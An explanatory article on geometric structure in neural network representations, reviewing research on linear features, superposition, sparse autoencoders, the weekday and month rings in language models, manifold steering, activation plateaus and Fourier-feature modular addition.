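# Geometric structure in neural network representations: circles, curves and what sparse dictionaries make of them

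## Directions, sparse dictionaries and features with more than one dimension

A neural network turns text or images into long lists of numbers that hold what it has computed about its input. When the inputs are related values, such as the days of the week, the numbers up to a hundred or shades of colour, their lists often form an ordered shape, such as a ring with Monday next to Tuesday or a curve that runs from small numbers to large. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have found such shapes in language models, vision models and networks trained on genomes. These shapes are a problem for the field's most popular tools, which rely on the simpler assumption that each concept has one direction to itself.

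### Activations and directions

An *activation* is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one token (a word or part of a word) or one patch of an image. An activation with a few thousand entries is a point in a space of a few thousand dimensions. Most language models are transformers, which keep one running vector per token, called the *residual stream*. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it. In an example from *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition* (Işık, 2026), the vector $x$ contains information about both "Michael" and "Jordan". A layer detects the two names together and computes a second vector $z$ that represents "plays basketball". The next layer receives $y = x + z$.

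Single entries of the residual stream need not mean anything. One could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and have an identical model with entirely different entries, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out. So researchers look for directions. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the view that each concept, or feature, is one direction in activation space and that its strength is the length along that direction:

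$$x \approx a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots$$

Here $v_i$ is the fixed direction of feature $i$, and $a_i$ is how strongly the feature is present. Word embeddings, the vectors that a language model assigns to words, are the classic example. The vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen", as if gender were a direction that one could add or subtract.

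Researchers differ in how much they take the hypothesis to cover. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Most of the papers they classified assume the hypothesis to justify using linear tools. A single counterexample would refute the strong version, that all features are directions, but no counterexample can refute the weak version, that some are. Lee and colleagues would prefer that researchers specify the model, layer, feature and data for each claim. Results from a network trained on the board game Othello support this. Linear read-outs of whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62–75% of the time, but accuracy rose to 99% when researchers used the categories "my piece" and "your piece" instead.

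### Superposition

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs to represent far more concepts than that. The *superposition* hypothesis is that models store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap slightly. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $d$, so a space of a few thousand dimensions has room for a very large number of them.

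Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a very small network that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Superposition works as long as few features are active at once, and the pentagon shows why. Its five directions are 72° apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along the two neighbouring directions and −0.81 along the other two. A threshold just above 0.31 removes the readings for all four inactive features. If two features that are not neighbours are both active at strength 1, the reading for each is only 0.19, while the reading for the inactive feature between them is 0.62. The same threshold then removes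 both active features and keeps the inactive one.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives bounds on the number of dimensions needed. If at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at a time, about $k^2 \log m$ dimensions suffice to store all $m$ and read each with a linear measurement. A non-linear decoder would need only about $k \log(m/k)$. The paper also distinguishes the direction that stores a feature from the direction used to read it. Suppose "cat" is stored along $(1, 0)$ and "happy" along $(1, 1)$, which are far from perpendicular. Measuring along $(1, -1)$ for "cat" and $(0, 1)$ for "happy" still recovers both exactly, because each measuring direction is perpendicular to the other feature's storage direction.

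### Sparse autoencoders

A researcher can record activations but does not know which directions went into them. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small second network that estimates the directions from a large collection of activations. In the notation of Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, it computes a code $z$ from an activation $x$, and a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ from the code:

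$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(xW), \qquad \hat{x} = zD$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The code has many more entries than the activation. Each entry, together with the row of $D$ that it multiplies, is a *latent*: one unit and the direction it writes. Training adjusts $W$ and $D$ to minimise

$$\lVert x - zD \rVert^2 + \lambda R(z),$$

where the squared error rewards a faithful reconstruction, $R(z)$ grows with the number of active latents (or with their total activity), and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. Some versions drop the penalty and put a fixed cap on the number of active latents.

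A sparse autoencoder (SAE) suits concepts that switch on and off independently, such as "is in French" and "is about dogs", when each has its own direction. If one latent points along the dog direction, an English text about dogs needs only one active latent. If the dictionary instead holds other directions in the same plane, such as the sum and difference of the two, the same text needs two. The sparsity penalty therefore favours one latent per concept, and the ban on negative values fits a concept that is either absent or present to some degree. The linear representation hypothesis describes an activation as a weighted sum of concept directions, and the SAE in effect tries to recover those directions and weights from activations.

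Neurons, the units inside a transformer's MLP layers (the layers that process each token separately), are an alternative to SAE latents. They do have their own axes, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that they form as sparse a basis as SAE latents. But each neuron is still a single direction, so it shares the difficulty described next.

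### Why a circle needs two dimensions

Suppose the seven days are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, so that day $k$, counting from Monday as 0, sits at $(\cos 2\pi k/7,\ \sin 2\pi k/7)$. Along the horizontal direction alone, Monday is at 1, Tuesday and Sunday are both at 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday at −0.22, and Thursday and Friday at −0.90. Tilting the direction separates the pairs but does not restore the order, because the days still run to one end of the line and back, so days from the two halves of the week interleave. If each day has its own perpendicular direction instead, all the days are equally far apart, and Monday is no closer to Tuesday than to Thursday. With both coordinates of the circle, neighbouring days stay next to each other, and "two days later" is the same rotation from any starting day.

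Not every pair of coordinates deserves to count as one feature, though. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a test. They treat a feature as a function that assigns a point in a small space to each input on which it is active, and they look at how the points are distributed. The feature is *reducible* if some rotation and shift of the space splits its coordinates into two groups, $a$ and $b$, such that at least one of these holds:

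- The distribution is *separable*, $p(a, b) = p(a)\,p(b)$, so that knowing $a$ gives no information about $b$. Their example is the latitude and longitude of places (an idealisation, since real cities are not spread that evenly).
- The distribution is a *mixture* of parts that never occur together, at least one of which has fewer dimensions. Their example is the breed of a dog with one axis per breed: a poodle has a value on the poodle axis and zero on the rest.

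A *multidimensional feature* is one that no rotation can split into independent coordinates or into a mixture with a sizeable lower-dimensional part. A circle is an example. If the horizontal coordinate of a point on the unit circle is 0.62, the vertical one must be about 0.78 or −0.78, and the two coordinates remain strongly dependent however the axes are rotated. A straight line meets the circle in at most two points, so no sizeable part of the circle lies on a line.

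Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no conditions with two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between $a$ and $b$ over all rotations; they estimate it in the plane by trying 1,000 angles. The mixture index is the largest share of points that lie within any one thin, straight band. A high separability index and a low mixture index point to a true multidimensional feature. Despite the name, a high separability index means that the feature is hard to separate. They used these scores to find rings of weekdays and months in two language models. As they acknowledge, the test is purely statistical. The scores have no natural cut-off, and they don't measure what the network does with the feature.

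An SAE has no single latent that matches such a feature. One latent can reconstruct only the points along its own ray, and two can reconstruct only the wedge between their rays. Because the sparsity penalty discourages keeping several latents active at once, training tends to spread many latents around the ring, each covering a short arc. This is called *tiling*.

### "Linear" and "one-dimensional" are separate claims

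In a July 2024 note in *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic considered whether such rings refute the linear representation hypothesis. Olah, who helped develop the 2022 formulation of the hypothesis, conceded that this definition had combined two claims: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. The second claim consists of two properties. Under *composition as addition*, the vector for two features present together is the sum of their vectors. Under *intensity as scaling*, a stronger feature is the same vector but longer.

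A ring can have both properties. Each point on it lies on a ray from the origin, and the rays together form a cone. Moving outward along a ray makes "Tuesday" stronger, while moving around the cone turns Tuesday into Wednesday. Olah considers the claim about adding and scaling much more fundamental than the claim that features are one-dimensional. If adding and scaling fail, many questions about how to read a network's weights reopen, whereas most existing methods would still work on multidimensional features with little change. For example, a read-out for "Tuesday" still works because it follows one ray of the cone.

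Engels and colleagues accept the distinction. Their circles are linear in that they lie in a low-dimensional flat subspace, and non-linear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension. Not everyone has adopted this usage, and the disagreement is over what "linear" means. Lee and colleagues list circles among the counterexamples to the strong hypothesis, while *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats them as compatible with linearity.

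Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) raise a more substantial objection in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. Some directions hold a number, such as a map coordinate or the cosine of an angle. Doubling a cosine gives either the cosine of a different angle or a value above 1, which is not the cosine of any angle, so scaling does not make the same feature more intense. Olah's picture can account for part of this, because scaling the cosine and sine together leaves the angle unchanged. Latitude is harder to account for, because the length along the direction is the value. Prieto and colleagues also warn that compressing ordinary one-dimensional features that tend to occur together can produce an ordered ring, so a ring alone does not refute even the one-dimensional version.

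The usual word for such a ring or curve is *manifold*. Here it means a curved, low-dimensional shape on or near which the activations for one concept lie. In the strict mathematical sense, a manifold is a space that looks flat when one zooms in far enough on any point. A smooth circle and the surface of a ball fit that definition, but seven noisy clumps of weekday activations do not obviously fit it. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that the term is "partly convention" and partly hope, and they adopt the strict sense as a working assumption. They then model an activation as a sum of points, one from each of a few manifolds. If every manifold is a single ray, the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis.

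### Three questions and the tools that answer them

Most of that paper's authors work at Goodfire, an interpretability company that has produced much of the 2026 evidence on curved representations. A good part of that evidence comes from one model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, so it helps to know who ran a study and on which model. For any reported shape, it also matters whether the shape is really there, whether the network uses it, and whether the points between the observed ones mean anything.

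The usual first check for a shape in a cloud of activations is *principal component analysis* (PCA). It computes how the coordinates vary together (the covariance matrix) and finds the perpendicular directions along which the cloud spreads most. Most pictures of rings are plots of the top two or three directions. PCA picks up unwanted variance along with the rest, as *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* (2022) notes of its use on brain recordings. It can also produce "phantom oscillations", which are wave-like patterns from data that contain no waves. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) attributes them to noise or to smoothness over time or space, and gives their signature as a different frequency on each component, with the slowest waves explaining the most variance. Discarding later components as noise could also lose real structure, since Olah suspects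 that they may keep neighbouring values far enough apart for the network to distinguish them.

A *linear probe* is a more targeted method, in which the researcher fits a linear map from activations to a known label and then tests it on held-out examples. For a ring of days, the label is the cosine and sine of each day's angle. With thousands of dimensions and only a few dozen prompts, a probe can fit almost any set of labels, so Engels and colleagues first reduced the activations to five principal components.

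A probe cannot show whether the network uses a representation. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation, meaning that the information is there to read, from its use, meaning that later layers depend on it. Showing use takes an intervention. In *activation patching*, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies part of the activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes to match. To test a ring, the researcher changes only the two coordinates in its plane, for example by moving Monday's point to Thursday's. Engels and colleagues also set everything outside the plane to its average, in case the day is also represented elsewhere. This tests whether the ring is enough to drive the answer. Testing whether the network can do without the ring takes the reverse experiment, which removes the ring and leaves the rest intact. Prieto and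 colleagues ran both kinds of experiment on a small network trained to tell in which compass quadrant one US city lies from another. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only the two map-coordinate directions, and to 22%, no better than guessing among four quadrants, when they removed only those two.

*Steering* also changes an activation during a run, usually by adding a vector. The standard recipe, described in Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, takes the average activation for several true statements, subtracts the average for similar false ones, and adds the difference to push the model towards truthfulness. This relies on the concept being a straight line. On a ring, the straight path from Monday to Thursday passes within a quarter of the radius from the centre, where no natural activation lies. *Manifold steering* instead follows a curve fitted to natural activations,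 which passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

If a model represents the days of the week as seven clumps in a ring, the points between the clumps may not mean anything. Olah suggests testing whether the model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, which would be some evidence for a continuous feature. Another test is to steer the model's activations into a gap and observe the output. Bhalla and colleagues did this on Llama-3.1-8B, moving between the average activations for neighbouring values such as Wednesday and Thursday, and the probabilities of the possible answers changed smoothly. Smoothness alone is weak evidence, because a network is a continuous function, so a small enough step will nearly always change its output by a small amount, whether or not the region means anything. A sensible intermediate answer at the halfway point, such as a mild temperature between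 cold and hot, would be stronger evidence than an even split between the two ends.

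## Days of the week and months of the year

The circle of weekdays is the best-studied shape of this kind. In 2024 it appeared to be continuous, with each moment of the week at its own place. Experiments from 2026 suggest that it is closer to seven separate states arranged in a circle, with little or nothing meaningful between them. Researchers have tested the months less.

### Rings among the latents of an SAE

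Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents by the similarity of their directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked for circles in the result. They grouped by direction because, when an SAE tiles a ring, each latent on it points in nearly the same direction as its neighbours. They found their rings this way without searching for weekdays in particular.

In GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, they sorted about 25,000 latents from one layer into 1,000 groups and inspected roughly half of the groups by eye. One group held the days of the week in a circle, another the months, and a third the years of the twentieth century, all in order. The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component reflected how strongly the day was present, which fits Olah's picture of rays that form a cone. When they ranked all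 1,000 groups by a combination of the separability and mixture scores, the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. It is unclear what some of the other high-scoring groups represent.

They repeated the search in Mistral 7B, training their own SAE with 65,536 latents. They linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours unless the directions differed too much. This gave about 2,700 groups, of which they inspected about 2,000. They found the days and the months again, but no other clear case. They could not say whether such features are rare, whether most have more than two dimensions, or whether the method misses them.

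At least a few other words fell in the gaps on Mistral's rings of days and months. "Weekend" landed between Saturday and Sunday, and the names of the seasons landed among the months, with "winter" between December and January.

The months probably form a circle because of a regularity in the training text. How often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them, and Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) proved that this accounts for the circle in word embeddings.

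### Changing the starting day

To test whether models use the rings, Engels and colleagues gave them calendar problems such as "Two days from Monday is", with every starting day and every interval from one to seven days (49 questions). They did the same for months, with intervals up to twelve (144 questions). Meta's Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the weekday questions and 143 of the month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 has both rings but got only 8 and 10 right, about as many as guessing would give, so a model can have the rings without being able to do this arithmetic.

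Mistral's wrong answers were also usually close to the right ones. In the paper's list of errors, 13 of the model's 18 wrong weekday answers were exactly one day too early, and 17 of its 19 wrong month answers were exactly one month too early.

In the main experiment, the researchers overwrote the two ring coordinates of the starting day at a given layer and replaced the rest of that word's activation with its average. They then compared the logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities) of the old and new correct answers. They tried six replacement days for each of the 49 questions, which made 294 runs per layer, compared with 1,584 for the months.

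In the early layers, writing two numbers in this way had almost the same effect as replacing the word's whole activation with one from a question about the other day. It usually worked better than replacing only the first five principal components, presumably because the remaining components still held traces of the old day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17 in both models, where attention copies the starting day to the last word of the question, so changing the original word after that has little effect on the answer.

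The ring from the SAE search also changed the model's answers. At layer 8 of Mistral, a ring fitted directly to the weekday questions put the new answer ahead of the old one by 2.58 logits on average, or odds of about 13 to 1. A ring in the plane found with the SAE gave a lead of 2.01 logits, or about 7 to 1. The SAE ring also carried over better to other layers. When both rings were reused two layers earlier, the SAE ring still gave a lead of 2.32 logits, while the directly fitted one had no effect. This is decent evidence that the clustering found real structure in the model.

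They also tried points off the circle, at 100 angles and at distances from the center of zero to twice the radius. They concluded from the pattern of Mistral's answers that the angle encodes the day.

These interventions show that the model uses the ring to represent the starting day, but not how it adds the interval. The answer also lies on a ring, at the last word of the question. In Mistral, this ring appears in a plot only after subtracting everything that the starting day and the interval predict separately. Engels and colleagues took this as a hint that the model adds by rotating around the circle. Llama-3.1-8B seems to add differently, using a general-purpose, base-10 addition module that Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) describes.

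Their last test examined the gaps between neighbouring days, which had so far appeared in the plots as separate clumps at the corners of a heptagon. They gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and plotted the activations for the day at layer 30. The early version lay a little towards Sunday and the late one a little towards Tuesday. "Morning" and "evening" had a similar effect. They concluded that the model can place intermediate times correctly on the circle, but they only plotted these points and did not test whether anything later in the model depends on the shift.

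### Steering along a fitted curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked more broadly whether moving an activation along the curve on which a concept lies changes the model's outputs in an equally orderly way. Most of the team works at Goodfire. The language experiments all use Llama-3.1-8B.

They began with the ring for the answer day. They read activations at layer 28 of 32, at the last token of questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", and averaged them over all the questions with the same answer. This gave seven averages, or centroids, one for each day. They then drew a periodic *cubic spline* through the centroids, which is a smooth closed curve made of cubic pieces that passes exactly through each given point. The spline formula, not any activation, determines the curve's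 path between the centroids.

They then built a matching curve for the outputs. For every question they recorded the probability of each day, plus the probability of all other tokens together. They took the square root of each of these eight numbers before averaging distances or fitting a curve, because straight-line distance between the square roots is (up to a constant) the *Hellinger distance*, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

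$$d_H(p, q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,\lVert \sqrt{p} - \sqrt{q} \rVert$$

This measure is more sensitive to changes in small probabilities. A shift from 100% Monday to 90% Monday and 10% Tuesday gives a distance of 0.23, while a shift of the same ten percentage points from an even split to 40% and 60% gives only 0.07.

The output distributions also form a ring. When the answer is Friday, the model puts most of the probability on Friday and much of the rest on Thursday and Saturday, so neighbouring days have more similar distributions than distant ones. Mistral's near misses showed the same tendency.

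The researchers also measured the distance between pairs of points along the activation curve and along the output curve. The two distances correlated at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. When they measured in a straight line through activation space instead, the correlations with the output distances fell to 0.89 and 0.53. On a perfect circle, straight-line distances would still correlate with distances around the edge at about 0.98, so the 0.53 for months suggests that the month curve is much less round than it looks in two or three dimensions.

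Seven days give few distances to compare, so the researchers added intermediate points from the splines on both curves. The correlation of 0.99 therefore shows that the two fitted curves have similar proportions, but it isn't strong evidence about the whole ring. Finding out what the model does with an activation from the middle of a gap between days requires steering.

To steer from one day to another, they compared two paths. Straight-line steering mixes the two centroids directly:

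$$\pi_{\text{lin}}(t) = (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1$$

Manifold steering mixes their positions along the curve, $u_0$ and $u_1$, and then looks up the corresponding point with the function $s$ that traces the spline:

$$\pi_{\text{m}}(t) = s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big)$$

They inserted activations from 50 steps along each path into the model and averaged the outputs over 16 questions. On the curved path from Monday to Thursday, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On the straight path, it jumped between days that are not adjacent, an effect the paper calls "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight paths, tokens unrelated to the task together had more probability than any single day. The interactive version in Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* shows this for Monday to Friday.

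Wurgaft and colleagues quantified the difference by measuring how far each steered output $p$ lay from the nearest point $q$ on the natural output curve, as $-\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}$, and adding this up along the path. A lower total means more natural outputs. They ran the same tests on letters of the alphabet and people's ages, two sequences that do not close into a ring.

| Task | Correlation with output distances, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Departure from natural outputs, manifold steering | Departure, straight-line steering |
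|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, manifold steering stayed 2.8 times closer to natural outputs than straight-line steering did. Some of this advantage may come from how much of the activation each method replaced rather than from the curve. Manifold steering replaced only the 64 principal components in which the curve lies and kept the rest. Straight-line steering replaced the whole activation with a mixture of averages, which also erased anything else the model had stored there about the particular question. This difference can hardly explain the order in which the days appear, since a straight path from Monday to Thursday does not pass through Tuesday.

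The researchers also ran the procedure in reverse, choosing a path along the output curve and using an optimiser to search for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths bent in much the same way as the activation curve. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match, they scored 0.77 for weekdays and 0.75 for months, compared with 0.42 and 0.32 for straight lines. Ages scored lowest, at 0.47 compared with 0.24 for straight lines.

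Manifold steering also works in more than one dimension. In one experiment, the model read a long random walk over a 5×5 grid whose squares were named with unrelated nouns. As a model reads such a walk, its activations for the nouns gradually take on the grid's layout. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a surface to these activations, and steering along one of its coordinates moved the predicted position horizontally with little vertical change. A small video model of a car on a hill gave comparable results.

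To use the method, someone must already know the concept's possible values, label the activations with them and, for letters and ages, supply their order. In every language task the concept was also the answer, so its structure appeared directly in the output. Nobody knows yet whether refusal or flattery, which the paper lists as harder targets, has a curve that could be fitted this way.

In a small independent check, *CLT features sharpen the cyclical day of week manifold*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, found the ring in both the activations and outputs of Google's Gemma-2-2b, with the days in the right order. The days were much less evenly spaced in the activations than in the outputs. One gap between neighbouring days took up 25% of the activation curve and another only 5%, where equal spacing would give 14%. The author did not test steering.

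### Plateaus

A model's output may not change gradually as an activation moves from Monday's to Tuesday's. One would expect gradual change if activations halfway between them meant something halfway between the two days. But in *Interim Research Report: Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) reported that real activations tend to sit on plateaus, regions where small changes barely affect the output. They suggested that the network may be correcting errors, so that a little noise does no harm.

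Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of prompts that differ in their last word and moved an early-layer activation from its value for one prompt to its value for the other in small steps. With dissimilar prompts, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. With similar prompts, it changed at a steady rate, as if both lay in the same stable region. The jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training, and did not appear in models with random weights.

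*Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, by Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), traced the effect in GPT-2 Large. Each layer flattens the plateaus a little more and steepens the cliffs between them, so the jump is sharpest when many layers separate steering from measurement. Freezing the output of the MLP layers eliminated the plateaus, while freezing attention made little difference.

Plateaus offer a rough way to tell natural activations from artificial ones. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations Composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* that artificial activations assembled from latents lacked the plateaus that surround real ones. So if activations naturally occur all around the weekday ring, the model should be about equally insensitive everywhere on it. If they naturally occur only at the seven days, sensitivity should rise between them.

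### Seven spokes

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) ran this test in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They built the ring as Wurgaft and colleagues had, with seven centroids and a periodic cubic spline, but steered at the weekday's own token and as early as layer 2. For the main test they used plain sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They avoided calendar questions because the seven weekday tokens then share 74% of the next-word probability, which could by itself force the output into seven steps. In the plain sentences, those tokens share 2%.

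For a sentence about day $s$ with activation $a$, they inserted

$$x = a + \sigma(u) - c_s,$$

where $c_s$ is the centroid of that day and $\sigma(u)$ is the point at position $u$ on the spline. This moves the activation around the ring and leaves everything else about the sentence in place.

As the activation moved at constant speed, the output advanced in steps, barely changing near each day and changing quickly in between. Steering at layer 28 instead made the change much smoother. The contrast between slow and fast change grew from layer to layer, as Shinkle and Heimersheim's account of plateaus predicts.

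They then measured sensitivity with the *Jacobian*, a table of how fast each coordinate of a late activation changes as each coordinate of the early one changes. They summarised overall sensitivity as the square root of the sum of the table's squared entries. On a map of the ring and its surroundings, this number had seven low points, one at each day. The low regions ran inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel, which gave the paper its title. That fits the earlier finding in Mistral that the angle, more than the distance from the centre, determines the day.

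The size of the effect depends heavily on how one measures it. In Llama, overall sensitivity was only 1.12 times as high between the days as at them, but for movement along the ring it was 3.71 times as high. The small overall ratio is not surprising, because it counts thousands of directions equally, most of them unrelated to weekdays. In Mistral 7B, the ratios were 1.30 overall and 6.68 along the ring. In GPT-2 XL, the effect was weak along the ring, at 1.34, and absent overall.

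These results change what we can infer from the smooth outputs of manifold steering. Wurgaft and colleagues had steered at layer 28, where only a few layers remain and a change in the activation passes almost directly into the probabilities, so a gradual shift from Tuesday to Wednesday is nearly guaranteed. When Gupta and colleagues steered the starting day at layer 2 on the same calendar questions, the outputs changed in steps again. The two experiments steered different rings, since layer 28 at the end of the question holds the answer and layer 2 holds the starting day. This difference makes the comparison informative, because an intermediate value that mattered to the calculation should survive the layers that perform it.

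### Looking for something between the days

Steps in the output suggest that the model does not use the gaps, but some input could still produce an activation there. Gupta and colleagues tested the two most plausible candidates, time of day and uncertainty about the day, and then examined ordinary text.

The test for time of day used sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." with 22 different clock hours. The hour had its own direction, almost perpendicular to the plane of the weekday ring, and 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside that plane. The remainder shifted the days as Engels and colleagues had reported, with early hours moving a day towards the one before and late hours towards the one after. But the shift was never more than 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. If position on the ring tracked time continuously through the week, with the middle of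 Monday at Monday's centroid, late Monday evening would lie nearly halfway to Tuesday. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy" or "notably dusty", moved the days about as far as the hours did.

Next they checked whether the model uses the small shift. They gave it openings such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and worked out the hour it predicted across 625 ways of writing a time. Moving the day's activation halfway to the next or previous day on the ring changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A step of the same length off the ring, in the direction that separates late from early, moved it 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier. So the model represents the time of day in a direction off the ring. This is the most convincing experiment in the paper because it doesn't depend on any theory of plateaus.

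The other possibility was that the points between two days represent uncertainty, so that a point between Monday and Tuesday might stand for "Monday or Tuesday" as steering shifts probability smoothly from one to the other. The researchers wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves.", with five degrees of preference between the two days, and read the activation at the full stop. As the preference weakened, activations moved towards the centre of the ring but stayed close to one day's spoke. At an even split, the average distance from the centre was 21–27% smaller than when the sentence committed to one day, and the angle from the nearest spoke had hardly changed. When a sentence favoured the other of the two days, most activations (76–95%) lay on that day's spoke.

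The researchers analysed the two clusters separately because the average of all these activations would have fallen between the two spokes, where there were few individual activations. Five other ways of expressing doubt, including odds and percentages, gave the same pattern. The evidence is weakest for neighbouring days, which are the pairs on either side of a gap, because their spokes are too close together for the clusters to separate cleanly.

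The ordinary text consisted of 49,678 short excerpts from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, each ending in the name of a weekday. At first sight, the results seemed to be evidence against the spokes. Activations for the same day were scattered over a typical distance of 0.65 ring radii, and neighbouring days are only 0.90 radii apart, so the clouds for different days overlapped and filled the gaps between them.

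Most of the scatter came from the surrounding text rather than the day. The researchers replaced the day at the end of each excerpt with each of the other six, which gave seven activations with an identical context. Different contexts shifted all seven together in different directions, but largely preserved the ring's arrangement and orientation. Subtracting the average of each set of seven reduced the scatter to 0.23 ring radii and left seven distinct clumps.

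### How far the result reaches

Gupta and colleagues' claim concerns the arcs between the days. They do not dispute that the circle exists or that the order of the days is real. They also give several reasons for caution. Researchers do not fully understand what causes plateaus, so low sensitivity is an imperfect sign that an activation is natural. The names of the weekdays also account for part of the pattern. When they removed the 14 weekday tokens from the output, the overall effect shrank considerably, but the seven peaks remained, and the same rise and fall appeared in random sets of other words.

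The spline may also be at fault. It is only a guess at the path between two days, and the model might behave less erratically along a different curve through the same seven points. In that case the days could still lie on a continuous ring, but the curve used for steering would be the wrong one. This objection applies less to the experiments on uncertainty and web text, because they look at where activations fall without intervention.

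The web test is also limited because every excerpt ended in one of the seven day names, apart from a comparison set that ended in other capitalised words. This excluded excerpts ending in ordinary lower-case words such as "weekend", which lay between two days in Mistral. One such word would not establish a continuum, and "weekend" names two days together more than a moment between them, but it would still be worth knowing how the model represents it.

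No one has repeated the tests on months, where the seasons already occupy some of the gaps. The paper acknowledges that weekdays may be an unusually favourable case for spokes, because there are only seven of them and English has a separate word for each. It leaves concepts with continuous values, such as colour, to future work.

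## Numbers and arithmetic

Engels and colleagues suspected that Mistral adds days by rotating around its weekday ring. Small networks trained only on addition work roughly this way, and researchers have reverse-engineered them almost completely. Large language models also store numbers on circles, but the circles they use for addition are not always the ones you would expect from the question.

### Addition by rotation

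In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder after dividing $a+b$ by 113. The network quickly memorised its training set, 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, but it answered the remaining pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through that set. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy *grokking*.

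By the end of training, the network placed each number $a$ on several circles, at the point

$$(\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{113}.$$

The whole number $k$ is the frequency, or how many times the numbers go round the circle between 0 and 113. A pair of directions that holds a cosine and sine like this is called a *Fourier feature*. Its period, the distance after which it repeats, is $113/k$.

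To add $b$, the network has to turn $a$'s point through the angle $wb$. The point consists of $\cos wa$ steps along the horizontal direction $(1,0)$ and $\sin wa$ steps along the vertical direction $(0,1)$. The turn carries $(1,0)$ to $(\cos wb, \sin wb)$ and $(0,1)$ to $(-\sin wb, \cos wb)$, so the point ends up at

$$\cos wa\,(\cos wb, \sin wb) + \sin wa\,(-\sin wb, \cos wb).$$

Its angle is now $w(a+b)$. Reading off the two coordinates gives

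$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb.$$

These formulas multiply something that depends on $a$ by something that depends on $b$, which no purely linear layer can do. In this network, attention and the MLP do it together. The output weights then score every candidate answer $c$ by

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc,$$

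which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct.

On a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30°, $8+6$ gives 2. The 8 is at 240°, with cosine and sine $(-0.5, -0.87)$, and the 6 is at 180°, with $(-1, 0)$. The cosine of the summed angle is $(-0.5)(-1) - (-0.87)(0) = 0.5$, and the sine is $(-0.87)(-1) + (-0.5)(0) = 0.87$. That point is at 60°, which is 2 o'clock. If each hour is scored by the cosine of its angle from that point, 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and the opposite hour, 8, scores −1.

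With 113 positions and $k=1$, the neighbours of the right answer would each score 0.998, barely less than the right answer's score of 1. The network widens this gap by adding the scores from five circles with $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and its two neighbours about −2 each.

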